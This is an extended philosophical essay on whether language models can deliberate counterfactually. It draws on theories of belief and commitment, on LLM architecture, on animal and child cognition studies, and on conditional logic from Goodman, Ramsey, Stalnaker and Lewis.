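# Do Language Models Have the Commitments That Counterfactual Deliberation Requires?

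## What are counterfactual deliberation and commitment?

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if something false were true, such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit". In counterfactual deliberation, a person works out what would follow from alternatives to what is or will be the case, compares them, and uses the comparison to reach a decision or judgement. People do this when they choose a route to work, and engineers do it when they ask whether a bridge would have stood with thicker cables.

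Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce counterfactual sentences fluently, but it is much less clear that they deliberate. Several philosophical accounts of reasoning imply that counterfactual deliberation requires both thoughts with propositional content and commitments that stay in force across contexts. There are serious grounds for doubting that a language model has either. Assessing this doubt requires care with terms, especially "commitment", which philosophers use both for a state of mind and for something closer to an obligation.

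### Writing, answering and deciding

Ana has to get to work on the morning of a storm. She can take the bus or the train, and she takes the train. "If Ana had taken the bus, she would have been late" is a counterfactual. Writing it takes only a command of grammar and some sense of which words go together. The sentence may be false, and the writer may have no opinion about whether it is true.

Answering correctly is harder than just answering. If somebody asks whether Ana would have been late on the bus, the right answer depends on the timetable and on whether the underpass floods. But people reach right answers in different ways, such as working them out, remembering a similar case, or getting lucky.

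To decide by comparing alternatives, Ana must consider the bus and the train, work out what would happen if she took each, and take the train because it came out better. If the bus had come out better, she would have taken the bus. If she had already made up her mind and then written two columns of reasons to satisfy her husband, she would not have been deliberating, though the page might look exactly as it would if she had.

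Someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. If Ana's timetable is out of date, she may get her counterfactuals wrong and still decide by comparing them. A student could answer every question on a test of counterfactual reasoning correctly and never use the answers to decide what to do. Test scores are therefore only indirect evidence about deliberation.

AI researchers also use the word "counterfactual" in ways that have little to do with deliberation by a model. Beckers (2026) describes a "counterfactual explanation" as an altered input that closely resembles the original but yields a quite different output. The small change shows which factors produced the original result. In this case, the researcher reasons counterfactually about the model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses "counterfactual tasks", which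 are trivial variations on familiar problems. People find these variations easy, but they can make a model's performance collapse.

### Propositional content and propositional attitudes

Propositional content is what a sentence or thought represents as being the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition because they mean the same thing. Propositional content can be true or false, can be negated, and can serve as a premise or a conclusion. Toothaches and tunes don't have propositional content.

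A propositional attitude is a state that a thinker has towards a proposition. Reports of these attitudes fit the pattern "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Someone else may have a different attitude towards the same proposition, such as doubt or fear.

Belief and supposition matter most for counterfactuals. To believe something is to regard it as true. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs are unified by their role in action, since believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. To suppose something is to take it as true for the sake of argument, without believing it. When Ana supposes that she takes the bus, she draws conclusions from that but does not walk to the bus stop. Her deliberation needs both attitudes, because she supposes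 the alternative and then uses her beliefs about storms and underpasses to work out what would follow. How many of those background beliefs she has to hold fixed is disputed.

Philosophers also disagree about what it is to have an attitude such as belief. Representationalists hold that a believer has an internal representation with the right content, which plays the right part in inference and action. Dispositionalists identify belief with a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, whatever goes on inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imaginary alien called Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. A dispositionalist can credit him with beliefs about field goals without knowing whether he has a brain. To find out whether a language model has beliefs, a representationalist will want to look inside the network, whereas a dispositionalist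 will mainly check whether its outputs form a coherent pattern.

### Two senses of commitment

In the psychological sense, a commitment is a standing belief, a belief-like state that persists and guides inference even when the person is not expressing it or thinking about it. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, goes on believing it for days without thinking about it, and then recalls it while watching a video about molluscs with his daughter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as "fixed points in deliberation", meaning that people are disposed to treat what they believe as true wherever it becomes relevant.

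Commitment in the social sense, or normative commitment, is a status that obliges a speaker to defend a claim, accept its consequences or withdraw it. When the commitment is a promise, it obliges the speaker to act.

A commitment can exist without the matching psychological state, and vice versa. Suppose Fred tells Wilma, "I'll do the dishes." As Geurts points out in *Normative evolutionary pragmatics*, Wilma may infer that Fred intends to do them, but the promise also makes him responsible for doing them, and responsibility is not a psychological state. If Fred has forgotten his promise by evening, he no longer intends to do the dishes, but he is still responsible for them, and Wilma is entitled to complain. Conversely, Wilma may have been certain all day that Fred would forget, but if she told nobody, nobody can call on her to defend the prediction.

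Assertions commit speakers in a similar way. If Fred says that the dishwasher is broken, Wilma may ask how he knows, point out that somebody will have to wash up by hand, or expect him to withdraw the claim if the machine starts. The philosopher Robert Brandom makes such commitments central to reasoning. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, he calls the beliefs that practical reasoning needs as premises "doxastic commitments".

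*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman, 2020) separates the psychological and the social less sharply. It derives the obligation to keep a promise from the mental state that the promise expresses. On this view, to promise is to express that one has resolved to do something. Resolving commits one to doing it, other things being equal, and a person who publicly expresses a state takes on the commitments that normally go with it. The normative sense of commitment therefore depends on the psychological one but remains distinct from it. Fred, who purported to have resolved to do the dishes, is still obligated to do them after he forgets.

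Stability also means something different in each sense. A standing belief is stable if the person keeps relying on it across different suppositions, wordings and occasions. A normative commitment is stable if it remains in force until the person fulfils it or properly withdraws it, even if they forget it. Both kinds of stability allow a person to change their mind for a good reason. The standard for standing beliefs should also be no higher than the one people actually meet. Some cognitive scientists think that human beliefs are divided into separate fragments, so a person can update one belief without updating another that is logically related to it.

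### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple units whose connections have numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights, but conversations in ordinary use after training do not change them.

The model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of them, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

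P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" will get a high probability. The system draws one token from the probability distribution over possible next tokens, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Unless the temperature is at its minimum, the same prompt can produce different text on different runs, so one answer is poor evidence of a standing belief.

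The context window is the stretch of tokens that the model can take into account at once, including the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at each token draw on what the network computed at earlier tokens. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which it puts at less than a twentieth of the size of frontier systems. In that model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. Information that is neither in the weights nor in the context cannot affect the next token. When a chatbot appears to remember last week's conversation, it is usually because the software has put saved text back into the context.

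Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of prompts and good responses, then on human rankings of responses. The model's output is still a continuation of a document. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that this document is a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and that the model completes the Assistant's turns.

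In another stage of post-training, the most capable models learn to write reasoning text, or a "chain of thought", before the answer. This text becomes part of the context, so it can influence what follows. Millière and Buckner note that it lets a model solve multi-step problems that it couldn't solve in a single pass through the network. They also cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct. A model's written comparison of two options therefore raises the same question as Ana's two columns.

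We cannot conclude that a language model has no beliefs just because it is a next-token predictor, an inference Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". The training objective shaped the system but does not fully explain what the trained system does, just as "it evolved to reproduce" does not fully explain what an animal does. Only a study of trained models can show what predicting the next token involves.

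### Model, instance and persona

Any commitments here could belong to the model, an instance, or a persona. The model is the trained network, which is the same in every conversation. An instance is one run of the model on one conversation. A persona is the character that the run presents, such as the helpful assistant.

Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the holder of beliefs, partly because it does not change during a conversation and partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit any coherent set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one chip may process many conversations at once and one conversation may move between data centres. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore favours "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs, tied to the thread of a conversation.

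Beckmann and Butlin agree that the conversation matters, but think a shared transcript is not enough to unify an instance. They cite an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, and it steered the line to that ending. If a different model took over halfway through, it would receive the words already written but not the plan. So on their view changing the model probably creates a new mind, if there are minds here at all, whereas on Chalmers's view the thread would continue.

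They also take personas seriously as candidates, provided a persona is a stable profile that one can identify again, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Marks and colleagues find it fraught to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one does to a character in a story.

What a stable commitment requires depends on whether the instance, the model or the persona holds it. Imagine that on Monday an assistant's output includes "I won't recommend that supplier again", and that on Tuesday, in a fresh conversation with no saved notes, the output recommends the supplier. If commitments belong to instances, no promise was broken, because the instance that recommended the supplier isn't the one that made the promise. The model is the same on both days, but its weights contain no trace of the promise. A complaint about Tuesday's recommendation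 resembles Wilma's complaint against Fred only if the persona holds the commitment, and anyone who takes that view has to explain how a character can owe something that no part of the system retains.

### The argument

The case against counterfactual deliberation in language models has four steps, reconstructed here from several accounts that are mostly about other questions.

1. Counterfactual deliberation requires states with propositional content.
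2. Counterfactual deliberation requires commitments that are stable across contexts.
3. Language models lack propositional content, or stable commitments, or both.
4. So language models do not deliberate counterfactually.

The first step depends on whether a creature could compare alternatives using something other than propositions, such as a mental map. Brandom's claim that practical reasoning needs beliefs as premises supports both steps. The second step needs a separate defence for each sense of commitment, because whether background beliefs have to stay fixed between suppositions is a different question from whether a reasoner has to be someone others can hold to a claim.

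Step 3 is mostly an empirical matter, and its two halves, content and commitment, call for different evidence. The first depends on whether anything in a model or its output really represents something as being so. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* sets out the sceptical argument that systems trained only on text cannot form the intentions that give words their reference. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to scepticism of this kind. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence of internal representations but regard it as debatable whether these amount to beliefs, in large part because outputs are unstable from prompt to prompt. This instability also matters for the second half, which depends on whether a model can take on a commitment at all and how stable its expressed beliefs are. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports initial experiments in which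 none of the candidate commitments served as a stable reference point under conversational pressure.

The argument is valid only if "commitment" means the same thing throughout. Proving that reasoners need standing beliefs, and that nobody can hold a chatbot to what it says, would not show that chatbots lack the beliefs that reasoning requires. The argument must also be about the same holder of commitments throughout. It would be a mistake to demand consistency across conversations from an instance that exists in only one.

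The conclusion is about how models decide, so a model's ability to write counterfactuals well and answer questions about them correctly would not refute it. But if experiments showed that models choose by comparing alternatives, and choose differently when the comparison comes out differently, at least one of the first three steps would have to be false.

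## Does counterfactual thinking require propositional content?

The argument that counterfactual thinking requires propositional content starts from the role a supposition must play in reasoning. For example, Ana supposes that she takes the bus and concludes that the flooded underpass would make her late.

Ana has to keep the supposition that she takes the bus separate from her beliefs. She also has to be able to negate it, because she also wants to know what happens if she doesn't take the bus. And she has to be able to combine it with things she learned at other times and for other purposes, such as a news item about the city's drains.

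Peter Geach, who credited the idea to Gottlob Frege, pointed out that the same proposition can be asserted in one place and unasserted in another. Ana's reasoning depends on this. If she works out that she would be late on the bus, and a friend then persuades her to take it, she can conclude that she will be late without redoing the reasoning. She can do this because she now believes exactly what she earlier supposed, that she will take the bus. If supposing and believing had different contents, nothing she worked out under a supposition would carry over when the supposition came true.

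This is a good reason to think that Ana's reasoning is propositional, but a weaker reason to think that all counterfactual thinking is, since a less sophisticated mind might get some of the same results by simpler means. For example, an animal that simulates a route while standing still keeps the simulation separate from its beliefs without labeling it as a supposition.

### Bermúdez on thinking without words

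José Luis Bermúdez's book *Thinking Without Words* is about animals, infants and early hominids. He grants that some of them really think, in that they have structured representations and reason about the consequences of their actions. But he argues that they cannot think thoughts containing NOT. *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez* (Butterfill, 2004) reconstructs his argument in two premises.

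1. To think a thought containing NOT, a thinker must be able to think about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another. Bermúdez calls this "intentional ascent".
2. Intentional ascent requires the ability to think about sentences.

So a creature without language cannot think that the cat is not here. The second premise rests on the idea that one can think about a thought only if it has a suitable vehicle, something that carries the thought and that the thinker can attend to. Bermúdez (2007) claims in *The Limits of Thinking Without Words* that only the sentences of a public language are suitable vehicles.

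Bermúdez's argument is meant to cover every truth-functional connective, quantifier, tense operator and modal operator. "If Ana had taken the bus, she would have been late" contains a past tense and the modal "would", so if Bermúdez is right, no creature without language can think it.

In *Animal reasoning and proto-logic* (2006), Bermúdez describes how animals without language might reason using simpler forms of negation and inference that don't require logical concepts. In "protonegation", the negation applies to a predicate rather than to a whole thought. A deer might represent the meadow as empty of wolves without thinking that it is false that a wolf is there. If the deer also connects wolves with danger, it can move from one representation to another, which Bermúdez calls "protoinference". A separate work, *Animal Reasoning*, objects that representing an absence would already amount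 to logical negation, and proposes that the animal merely registers a mismatch between what it expected and what it found.

Both premises of the main argument are open to attack. Butterfill objects that Bermúdez states the first without arguing for it. Someone who thinks that the cat is not here is thinking about a cat, but does not seem to be thinking about truth-values in anything like the same sense. If the thinker never exercises the ability to think about truth-values, it is unclear why having it should matter. Bermúdez supports the second premise by eliminating rival vehicles, but he also admits that we have little idea what the vehicle of nonlinguistic thought might be, so he can hardly have ruled it out. *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* (2007) adds that if the argument is read in the way that would threaten research on animals' thoughts about thoughts, a parallel argument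 would also show that animals cannot think the simple causal conditionals that Bermúdez allows them.

Bermúdez has not shown that negation needs language, but it doesn't follow that any particular animal can negate a thought. His distinction between a general NOT, which applies to any thought, and a narrow contrast, such as present and absent, is useful even if it has nothing to do with language. Children seem to move from the narrow contrast to the general NOT. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman (2024), in *The development of negation in language and thought*, point out that to express a negation, a child must be able both to think the negated thought and to find words for it. Children's early "no" expresses less than a negated thought. A toddler who says "no" to spinach is refusing it, and need not be denying that anything is true.

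### Rats at a fork

Rats in a maze sometimes stop at a fork and look one way, then the other. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, as rats chose between the arms of T-shaped mazes. Many hippocampal cells fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place, so researchers can estimate from their activity which place the brain is representing. As the rats made their decisions, the represented place moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. It moved ahead much more than behind, which suggests that the activity represented where the rat might go rather than where it had just been.

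Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found a faster version of this. Activity alternated between two upcoming paths at 8 Hz, representing each for about an eighth of a second at a time. The alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the choice point. But according to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, it did not appear to control directly which path they took. This matters because a rat that represents both paths and then turns left out of habit is no more deliberating than Ana is when she writes her two columns after making up her mind.

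These sweeps are also about options that are still open. Steiner and Redish (2014), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*, looked for something closer to "I should have done the other thing". They trained four rats to run around a ring with four feeding stations, each with its own flavour (banana, cherry, chocolate or plain). When a rat reached a station, the pitch of a tone signalled how long it would have to wait for food (up to 30 seconds for two of the rats and up to 45 for the others). The rat could wait, or give up the offer and move on. Each session lasted an hour, so waiting at one station left less time for the others. Steiner and Redish used each rat's choices to work out the longest wait it would usually accept for each flavour that day.

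Steiner and Redish examined sequences in which a rat skipped an offer that was good by the rat's own standards and then met a bad one at the next station. They compared these with two other sequences that also ended in disappointment but involved no mistake by the rat. In one, the rat waited for the good offer and then met the bad one. In the other, both offers were bad and the rat rightly skipped the first.

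Over 47 sessions, they recorded 951 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and 633 in the ventral striatum, two areas that help to evaluate outcomes. After a mistake, the rats tended to pause and look back towards the station they had skipped, and activity in both areas represented the entrance to that station more strongly than any other. Neither kind of bad luck produced this pattern. The rats were also more likely to accept the bad offer after a mistake, although the difference was statistically clear for only one of the two controls (p = 0.01, compared with p = 0.06 for the other). When they got the food, they hurried through it. They were also more likely to accept the bad offer when neural activity represented the skipped station more strongly relative to the current one, but only after mistakes.

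So in this study, representing an alternative does go with a difference in choice, but what the rats represented is less certain. Steiner and Redish identified a station from the activity that normally followed a rat's arrival there. A match shows that the rat's brain was in a state like the one it is in on reaching, say, the cherry station. Thinking "if I had waited at cherry, I would be eating by now" might produce that state, but so might a vivid memory of having been at cherry. Recency alone can't explain such a memory, because the control rats had passed a station just as recently. But a bad offer might bring the memory back only when the rat has passed up a good one. The representation of the missed food itself was weak and not statistically significant. Steiner and Redish note that people, too, regret what they did more than what they missed. That may be right, but the study still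 lacks direct evidence that the rats represented how the other choice would have turned out.

The rats' behaviour doesn't settle the question either. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* describes a version of the task for people. Like the rats, people responded differently to mistakes than to bad luck, but after a mistake they were less likely to accept a bad offer, whereas the rats had been more likely to.

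Pence (2020), in *Four Paradigms in Comparative Psychology*, thinks that we can never learn from behaviour alone what animal thought is like, and that neuroscience now gives us good grounds for crediting rats with basic forms of reasoning. Neural recordings make it hard to maintain that rats respond only to what is in front of them, but they are much less informative about whether the rats' representations have anything like propositional structure.

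### Choices not taken

Research on people and monkeys provides better evidence that comparing alternatives affects what a brain goes on to do. Miyamoto, Rushworth and Shea, in *Imagining the future self through thought experiments*, propose that two regions near the front of the brain have different roles: the frontopolar cortex keeps track of what a person might have done instead, and the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex compares what they might do in future. In their example, a social media influencer posts a picture of a cat, and her frontopolar cortex keeps track of the political post she could have written. When she considers quitting to open a restaurant or drive a taxi, she relies on her anterior lateral prefrontal cortex.

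Some of the evidence for the first region comes from macaques that judged whether they had seen a picture before, then bet on their judgement. When the researchers temporarily silenced part of the frontopolar cortex, the monkeys recognised pictures as well as before, but their bets on new pictures became a worse guide to whether they were right. Miyamoto and colleagues argue that judging a picture to be new involves counterfactual thinking, because the monkey has to recognise that the scene doesn't match its actual past. This seems a stretch, and the more direct evidence is that brain activity tracks the reward value of the option not chosen, both in this region in people and across a wider stretch of prefrontal cortex in macaques.

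For the second region, the key experiment gave people a choice between two tasks. In one, success depended on their skill at judging which way a cloud of dots was drifting. In the other, the direction was obvious but the reward came only some of the time. To choose well, they had to compare how they would probably do at the first task with the odds of a reward in the second. Disrupting the region with magnetic stimulation changed how people chose between the tasks but not how well they judged the dots. The comparison therefore affected the choice and was separate from doing the task.

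But none of this requires a proposition. The value of an unchosen option could be a single quantity, which can't be logically negated or used as a premise. Miyamoto and colleagues say it is still an open question how the two regions generate scenarios, and whether monkeys, which have no clear equivalent of the second region, can imagine their own future actions.

### Maps, mental models and similarity

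If thought doesn't have to take the form of sentences, it might take the form of maps. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, and its parts recombine, so moving the symbol for the café represents a town with a different layout. Some inferences also need no extra step, because placing the church north of the café and the café north of the river already places the church north of the river. A creature with a mental map could compare two routes by tracing each of them.

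A map can easily show that a café is on Mill Street, but it can't easily show only that the café is not on Bridge Street, or only that it is on one of the two streets. Leaving Bridge Street blank doesn't show that the café isn't there, because a blank might just mean that nobody has looked. We could add a crossed-out café to the map, but the cross would then work like the word "not".

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird holds that people reason with mental models, small-scale representations of the possibilities a claim allows. On this view, someone thinking about a counterfactual has one model of the facts and another of the imagined alternative. These models are more like scenes than sentences, but they need annotations, including a symbol for negation and a record of which model represents the facts. Without that record, nothing in the models distinguishes a supposition from a belief.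 Causal models, which represent what depends on what, are another alternative to sentences.

Cameron Buckner, Millière's co-author on the survey of language models, has tried to identify the minimum a thinker needs to make a rational inference. On his account, a practical inference is basically categorisation and doesn't require a premise in the form of a sentence. An animal sees its situation as the kind that calls for a certain action because the situation resembles others it has met. This is more than a reflex because the judgement of similarity depends on how the animal itself represents its options, and because the animal has some control over that judgement. For instance, it might hesitate when the resemblance is poor.

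This is a plausible lower bound for inference, but counterfactual deliberation requires more. Recognising that a path looks like one that led to food is different from comparing it with another path. Similarity is also most useful in situations close to those already experienced, whereas Ana can ask how she would get to work if the city had never built the underpass, even though she remembers no morning like that.

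### What children can do, and when

Studying young children can help distinguish these abilities, because children acquire them at different ages. Redshaw and Ganea review evidence of this gap in *Thinking about possibilities* (2022). Measurements of pupil size suggest that 14-month-old infants can represent two mutually exclusive possibilities at once, but most children don't consistently prepare for two possible futures until they are between four and six years old.

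Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested such preparation with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The experimenter drops a ball into the top, and it comes out of one of two openings at the bottom. To be sure of catching it, you have to put a hand under each. Two-year-olds and great apes tend to cover just one opening, while most four-year-olds cover both.

According to the psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey, a child who covers one opening has imagined the ball's path once and taken the result as what will happen. She has represented a possibility without representing it as merely possible. To do that, she would need something like the concept expressed by "might", since if the ball might come out on the left, it might also not. Leahy and Carey explain another common mistake in the same way. An experimenter hides one sticker under a single cup and another under one of a pair of cups.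 A child who gets one pick should take the single cup, where a sticker is certain, but three-year-olds often pick one of the pair. These children seem to have imagined the second sticker under a particular cup and then treated its location as settled.

Not everyone thinks young children lack the concept. The researchers who ran the pupil study suggest that young children understand possibilities well enough and have trouble only with planning their actions. Redshaw and Ganea suggest that infants might have only implicit access to the two possibilities, perhaps through a mechanism like the one in the rat hippocampus, without being able to think about how one relates to the other. Two- and three-year-olds also say "maybe" and "might" when they suspect something but can't be sure. The psychologist Paul Harris takes this to show that they know the one possibility they imagine might not be true.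 That fits badly with Leahy and Carey's account, unless "maybe" at that age expresses only a lack of confidence.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as counterfactual reasoning. In one study, three- and four-year-olds in Peru and the United States saw how something worked and then said what would happen if one part of it were different. Those who did well also tended to be good at pretend play. Some researchers count success on this task as counterfactual reasoning, but Eva Rafetseder and Josef Perner don't, because a child can pass such tests by applying a general rule without considering what actually happened. Their own test is a story in which two children walk across a clean floor in muddy shoes. If one of them had taken her shoes off, would the floor be clean or dirty? It would still be dirty, because the other child's shoes were muddy too. Many six-year-olds in their experiments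 answered "clean", which fits the sensible rule that floors stay clean without muddy shoes but overlooks the other child's shoes.

The test may be harder than it looks because the child has to follow a story and keep track of two characters. Angela Nyhout and Ganea replaced the story with a box that lit up when certain blocks were on it. Four- and five-year-olds could correctly say that the box would have stayed lit without one block if another was enough to light it, which is the same logical problem as the muddy floor. Most likely, these children can keep to the facts when the facts are few and in plain view, but the stories require them to remember and interpret more than they can manage. Redshaw and Ganea say that at about four to six, children become able to imagine how the present would be if the past had gone differently.

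By then, children also report regret. In one experiment, four- to nine-year-olds learned that a reward they had missed was better than the one they got. They were more likely to say they felt worse if they could have got the better one by choosing differently. Steiner and Redish drew the same contrast between mistakes and bad luck, but the children could say how they felt.

Language may help children learn to think about possibilities. Redshaw and Ganea describe one proposal in which children learn simple uses of words like "may", as in "you may go now", and extend them to claims such as "he may be at work". On this proposal, repeated use then helps the concept mature. This would support a weaker version of Bermúdez's claim, in which language is one route to thinking about possibilities rather than the only one.

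### What propositional content adds

Suppose the most generous reading of the rat studies is right. A rat stops at a fork, represents what lies down each path, and takes the left one because it evaluates that path as better. If it had evaluated the right path as better, it would have gone right. Denying that this rat is deliberating by comparing alternatives would be arbitrary. If rats do this, counterfactual deliberation in the broad sense does not require thoughts that can be negated and used as premises.

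A defender of the requirement could reply that the rat at the fork is thinking about options that are still open, and that it is harder to think about what would have happened if one had acted differently. Only the regret study tests for this harder kind of thinking, and a selective memory might explain its results. A weaker reply is that the rat's representations do have propositional content, because they represent food as being down the left path and can be wrong. This makes the requirement so weak that even a map meets it.

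Even on the generous reading, Ana can do much that the rat can't. She can ask what would happen if she didn't take the train, which covers the bus, a taxi and staying at home. A sweep of the rat's hippocampal activity always follows a particular path, never just "not the left one". The rat's alternatives also come from the maze it knows, while Ana can suppose that almost anything she believes is false. She can wonder how her morning would have gone if her employer had never moved offices, or if the council had spent the drainage money on a park.

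She can also state her reasons. If she tells her husband that the bus would have been late because the underpass floods, he can tell her that the council fixed the drains last year. She can then give up the premise that the underpass floods and keep the rest. New experience can change what a rat represents at a fork, but nobody can identify the premise that was wrong.

Step 1 of the argument against language models is therefore too strong. Choosing between a few familiar options may not require propositional content, but an engineer who asks whether a bridge would have stood with thicker cables does need it, as does anyone whose suppositions can be about anything. If language models had no propositional content, they could not deliberate as the engineer does, but they might still compare options in something like the way the rat may. The negations, far-fetched antecedents and stated reasons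 in their text don't settle whether they have propositional content, because these are features of the sentences.

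## Must background beliefs stay fixed between suppositions?

When Ana supposes that she takes the bus, she relies on her beliefs about storms and the underpass to work out what would happen. According to step 2 of the argument against language models, such commitments must be stable across contexts. But Ana can't keep all her beliefs, because she has to set aside her belief that she will take the train. A theory of counterfactuals therefore has to explain which beliefs a thinker may keep when she supposes something false. To assess step 2, we also need to know whether she must keep the same beliefs when she then supposes something else.

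### Goodman's match

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman considered a match that nobody struck. It seems true that if somebody had struck it, it would have lit. But a struck match lights only if there is oxygen, the match is dry, the wind is light, and other conditions hold, and the list of conditions seems to have no end. Someone reasoning about the match can't keep every fact except that nobody struck it, because another fact is that it never lit. If she keeps that fact, along with the oxygen and the light wind, she can argue that the match would have been wet.

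Goodman suggested that we keep only the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains why this term is hard to define. Logical compatibility is too weak, since a match can be struck and stay unlit without contradiction. Defining a cotenable fact as one that would still have held if somebody had struck the match is circular, because the definition relies on another counterfactual.

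Adding to a supposition can also reverse the conclusion. The match would have lit if somebody had struck it, but not if somebody had struck it in a room without oxygen. A person who believes both of these things has not changed her mind about anything. Her conclusions differ because only the longer supposition conflicts with her belief that there was oxygen.

### Adding a supposition to what one believes

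In *General Propositions and Causality*, written in 1929, Frank Ramsey described how people argue about a conditional. They add the "if" part hypothetically to what they already know and argue on that basis about the "then" part. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test.

Ramsey's example is a man who turns down cake because he thinks it would upset his stomach. A friend thinks it would have done him no harm. They agree that he didn't eat the cake and has no stomach ache, and may differ only in their rules for judging, which Ramsey put in the form "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". The background to a counterfactual therefore includes general rules as well as particular facts.

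Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, extended the test to suppositions the thinker believes are false. The thinker adds the supposition to her beliefs, makes whatever adjustments consistency requires, and checks whether the consequent is then true. Stalnaker's example is an opinion survey from the Vietnam War with the statement "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons." Someone who thinks the United States will use nuclear weapons whatever China does should answer "true". Her belief about the weapons survives the supposition because, in Stalnaker's words, "the rational man does not change his beliefs without reason". This is a modest requirement of stability, since it concerns how a supposition affects someone's current beliefs and does not require her to hold the same beliefs later.

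There is usually more than one way to restore consistency. Belief revision theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s, gives this problem a formal treatment. Let K be the set of a person's beliefs, and let K * A be the set she would have after revising K to include A while giving up as little as possible. The Ramsey test then becomes a formula:

Accept "if A, then C" exactly when C is in K * A.

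To revise her beliefs by A, a reasoner first gives up enough of them to stop ruling A out, then adds A and draws the consequences. Which beliefs she gives up depends on how entrenched each one is, meaning how unwilling she is to part with it. Suppose Ana wonders what must have happened if a colleague took the bus this morning and arrived on time. That conflicts with her beliefs that there is a storm, that the underpass floods in storms, and that the bus uses the underpass. She can hear the storm and has seen the floods, so she gives up the belief about the route and concludes that the bus went another way. If her order of entrenchment changed halfway through, she could start from the same beliefs and reach a different conclusion. So her conclusions are consistent only if both her beliefs and their order of entrenchment stay fixed.

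Gärdenfors showed that the formula causes problems if K contains conditionals as well as ordinary beliefs. Suppose K includes Ana's belief that if she takes the bus, she'll be late. That conditional stays in K whenever she learns something new without giving anything up, so the formula requires that lateness still follow from taking the bus. But suppose she had no view about diversions and now hears that buses are going over the hill today. She should stop accepting the conditional, even if she keeps all her other beliefs. One response is to treat a conditional as a description of how she would revise her beliefs, rather than as another belief in K. On that view, a change in someone's answer to a counterfactual question doesn't show that she has dropped any of her ordinary beliefs.

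A second problem is that revising one's beliefs is not quite the same as thinking counterfactually. We know that somebody killed Kennedy. If we learned that Oswald didn't do it, we would conclude that someone else did. But if Oswald hadn't done it, then as far as we know nobody would have. We believe that Kennedy was killed about as firmly as we believe anything, yet the counterfactual requires us to give that belief up. The philosopher William Starr compares ordinary "if" sentences to extending one's beliefs and counterfactuals to revising them. The comparison is helpful, but the Oswald case shows that a counterfactual needs its own ordering of which beliefs to give up first.

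### The nearest worlds

Stalnaker also proposed that "If A, then C" is true if C is true in the possible world where A is true that otherwise differs least from the actual world. David Lewis's version allows several worlds where A is true to tie as closest to the actual world, and requires C to be true in all of them.

These are accounts of truth, so they don't imply that anybody has stable beliefs. A counterfactual about a match could be true on a planet without minds. But they explain why a thinker's beliefs matter when she tries to get the answer right. Stalnaker imagines wondering what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The boss in that imagined world has the same habits as the real one, so Stalnaker could learn something about that world by asking the boss's secretary what mood he was in.

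Stalnaker's account also links different suppositions, because it requires a single ordering of worlds, by their resemblance to the actual one, for every supposition. Suppose Ana would carry an umbrella if she took the bus, and would take the bus if she carried an umbrella. Then both suppositions must select the same world, so if she would be late under one, she would be late under the other.

Lewis at first judged resemblance between worlds by our ordinary sense of overall similarity. Kit Fine pointed out that this gives the wrong answer in a case where President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But Lewis's standard implies that there wouldn't have been, because a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins.

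*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979) ranks the priorities for judging how similar a possible world is to the actual one. The first is to avoid large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature. The second is to keep as large a region of history as possible exactly as it was, and the third is to avoid even small breaches of law. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. In ordinary cases, a thinker who follows this ranking keeps her beliefs about the laws and about history up to shortly before the supposed event, then works out the later events afresh.

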